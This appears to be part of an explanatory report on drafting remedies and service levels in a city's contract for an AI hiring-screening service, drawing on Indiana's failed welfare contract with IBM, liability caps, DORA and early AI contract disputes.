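Even a reasonable remedy may be worth little if another clause limits it. If the supplier were wholly responsible for the $4.4 million loss, the city could recover these amounts:

| Clause in the contract | Most the city could recover |
|---|---|
| The service credit is the sole remedy | $10,000 |
| Damages can't exceed 12 months' fees, a limit that model providers commonly use | $1.2 million |
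| The cap doesn't apply to discrimination claims | $4.4 million |

Contracts also often set a lower cap on damages for "consequential" losses, which follow less directly from the breach. A supplier could argue that a payment to rejected applicants is a consequential loss. The city should therefore list rescreening costs and discrimination claims as direct losses.

Courts sometimes set such limits aside. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a court to reject an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but a city that negotiated the limit with good legal advice would have a weaker case. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code lets a buyer use other remedies when an exclusive one fails "of its essential purpose". The Code covers sales of goods, and whether it applies to cloud services is uncertain.

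A clause that offers only repair might fail in this way if the supplier can't fix its model. A $10,000 credit that the supplier pays on time probably hasn't failed, because it was only meant to provide a small payment.

Fraud is a stronger reason to set aside a liability limit. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product. A supplier that invented its fairness results might face a similar claim, although the ruling didn't concern a customer's contract.

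### Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system. People would apply online or through a call centre instead of seeing a caseworker. The case shows what can happen when a public body measures a complicated service by a list of indicators, although it involved automated welfare administration rather than AI, and state officials still made the final eligibility decisions.

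The new system started in 12 counties in October 2007 and eventually reached 59 of the state's 92. Callers couldn't get through, and applications for benefits such as food stamps and medical cover were late. Yet IBM consistently met 19 of its 24 key performance indicators, including those for system availability, document scanning and performance reporting, according to the Indiana Court of Appeals' *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014). IBM kept missing the indicators for timeliness, and the state estimated that at least 80,000 of a million applications were late over 12 months.

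The contract gave IBM little financial reason to fix this. A missed indicator cost it between $500 and $5,000, amounts that the state called "miniscule". The contract was worth an average of about $10.8 million a month, so a $5,000 payment was less than 0.05% of a month's fees. The accuracy measures were due to start only after every county had switched to the new system, which never happened.

In March 2009, the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM replied that 21 of them didn't correspond to any measure in the contract and six concerned standards that weren't yet in force. By IBM's count, that left nine concerning standards it had to meet at the time. The two sides agreed on a plan to correct the problems, but applications were still late that September, and in October the state terminated the contract.

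The state and IBM sued each other. After a six-week trial in 2012, the judge found no material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify termination, and ordered the state to pay IBM $52 million before interest. "Neither party deserves to win this case," the judge said, according to Law360 (2012). The judge weighed IBM's failures against the benefits the state had received, such as less fraud and a paperless system, and accepted IBM's payment of liquidated damages for missed indicators as another way of performing its duties.

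In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, which would have let a supplier keep failing for a few thousand dollars at a time. The contract made liquidated damages the sole remedy for certain losses, but it expressly preserved the state's right to terminate. It also allowed termination for a series of small breaches that were together "material considering this Agreement as a whole". The court held that IBM's repeated failures met that standard, although no single failure was serious enough on its own.

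The two higher courts disagreed about how much the contract's stated purpose mattered. The Indiana Court of Appeals had treated the policy objectives, such as accurate and timely decisions, as central to the agreement. The Indiana Supreme Court pointed to a clause under which the objectives couldn't add to IBM's duties. The objectives mattered mainly because one of the performance standards was IBM's effort to help the state achieve them. A sentence about fair hiring at the start of the city's contract would similarly have little effect by itself. The city would need a term that made fairness part of the supplier's performance.

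Mondaq's *Service performance remedies in outsourcing agreements* concludes from the earlier rulings that buyers should measure whatever will decide whether the project succeeds and should not accept service credits as the exclusive remedy. The city should also start measuring in the first month and attach the largest payments to the most important measures.

### What Indiana recovered

The Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) settled the amounts nearly ten years after the termination.

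| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees the state had paid IBM | $437 million |
| Damages IBM owed the state | $128 million |
| Equipment and subcontract fees the state owed IBM | $49.5 million |
| Net payment to the state, after a small sum for extra work | $78.2 million |

Most of the damages covered the extra cost of the replacement system, which the courts treated as a direct loss, capped by the contract at $125 million. Justice Slaughter disagreed because the state had replaced IBM's system with a different and more expensive one. Slaughter would have treated the extra cost as a consequential loss, capped at $3 million. On that view, the state could have owed IBM about $47 million. Slaughter also warned that future suppliers might avoid the state or charge it more.

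IBM's claims show the difference between a penalty and a price. The trial judge refused IBM $43.4 million in "deferred fees" because it hadn't shown that the sum was reasonable as liquidated damages. But the state had to pay $40 million to take over seven of IBM's subcontracts, even though IBM had broken the main contract. Those fees were the agreed price of the subcontracts and didn't depend on a breach, so they weren't a penalty. Before signing, the city should check what it would have to pay to keep its data, logs and test results after termination.

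### When the buyer contributed to the breach

IBM argued that events outside its control had made the work harder. A recession and floods had increased demand for benefits, and a new state health insurance plan had brought in more applications than the state predicted. The Indiana Supreme Court held that none of this excused IBM. The contract had a procedure for requesting changes after a downturn and required notice of a natural disaster, but IBM had neither requested changes nor given notice. It had already received extra fees for the insurance plan.

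The city could include a similar procedure for changes in its recruitment. If it started an apprenticeship scheme, the supplier would have 15 days to say how the scheme might affect its results. But some effects would become clear only later, so for the fairness measures the 15 days should start when the supplier receives the figures.

A claim for damages also requires the city to separate its own mistakes from the supplier's. Suppose an audit finds that the service wrongly rejected 40 people from the smaller group, 30 because the city required a licence that the job didn't need and 10 because the model marked them down for their names. The parties could agree in advance to divide the cost of any claim according to the share of wrongful rejections each caused. The supplier would then pay $62,500 of a $250,000 legal bill.

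The EU model clauses divide some of these costs through indemnities. The supplier covers claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights" that arise from the AI system or the supplier's data, and the buyer covers similar claims about its own data. Neither indemnity mentions discrimination, so a city that wants the supplier to cover such claims should name them.

Whatever the contract says, the city probably can't avoid liability to applicants by blaming the software. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that a US court rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, rather than the government itself, was responsible for any classification based on viewpoint. The case concerned the Constitution, not hiring, but Sidley considers the principle broadly applicable.

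### Passing duties down the supply chain

The supplier may have to pay for another company's mistake, so it will want matching promises from that company. GSA's June 2026 draft has separate clauses for four roles, which Crowell & Moring lists as the model's developer, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it, and the company that delivers the finished service. The city's supplier would probably fill the last two.

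This division makes sense because each company can promise only what it controls. The developer can give notice of changes and provide test results. The integrator can take responsibility for the instructions and filters it adds to the model. The main supplier should still be responsible to the city for the whole service, or each company could blame the others. Indiana's contract with IBM set performance measures for the company's management of subcontractors as well as its own work.

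The deadlines in the two contracts also need to be compatible. If the supplier has 15 days to correct a fault for the city, and the model's developer has the same 15 days to correct it for the supplier, the supplier will almost certainly be late. It should ask the developer for a 10-day deadline or be ready to switch models. Both contracts also need to use the same test. Otherwise the service could fail the city's test while the model passed the developer's, and the supplier would have no claim against the developer.

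### Laws that require measurable targets

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed technology contracts for banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to set "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". The firm must be able to monitor the service and have problems corrected without undue delay. The contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

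DORA doesn't require any of the targets to concern fairness or explainability. A bank that used AI to decide on loans could comply with this part of Article 30 by setting targets only for uptime and response time, although other laws would still prohibit discrimination. Article 30 also doesn't require service credits. Its main value for AI is that it gives the bank a legal reason to insist on targets when a supplier would prefer to promise only its best efforts.

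US federal agencies have a similar tradition, performance-based contracting, which Congress made the preferred way to buy services in 2000. The agency describes the result it wants, sets measurable standards and a method of checking them, and adds financial incentives where appropriate. The approach suits a screening service fairly well, because the agency doesn't have to specify how the model works. But a contract can have plenty of measurable standards and still give too little weight to what matters most, as IBM's 19 successful indicators show.

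### Disputes over AI contracts

Customers have started to sue over AI products, but the known cases offer little guidance on fairness or explainability. Ferrarin (2026), in *Health System Says AI Co. Botched $32M Software Project*, reports that a Catholic health system accused a technology company of breaking their service agreement by failing to bring the health system's data together on one platform. That dispute concerns an alleged failure to deliver a product. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a breach of contract claim in a lawsuit over confidentiality agreements. The lawsuit concerns the quality of ChatGPT's advice, and OpenAI's standard terms don't promise accurate output.

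No court appears to have published a ruling on whether a supplier missed a service level for fairness or explainability, perhaps partly because few contracts contain such a service level. Courts also rarely decide claims of material breach like Indiana's, according to JD Supra, and many commercial contracts send disputes to private arbitration. A city that signed the draft terms would therefore have to rely on general contract law and on cases about other subjects (ships, tyres and welfare offices).

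The city should also try to stay out of court, since the Indiana trial alone involved 92 witnesses and 7,500 exhibits. The contract could make the independent tester's count binding unless it contained an obvious error, and let the city deduct the $10,000 from its next payment. The supplier would then have to decide whether to sue to recover the $10,000.
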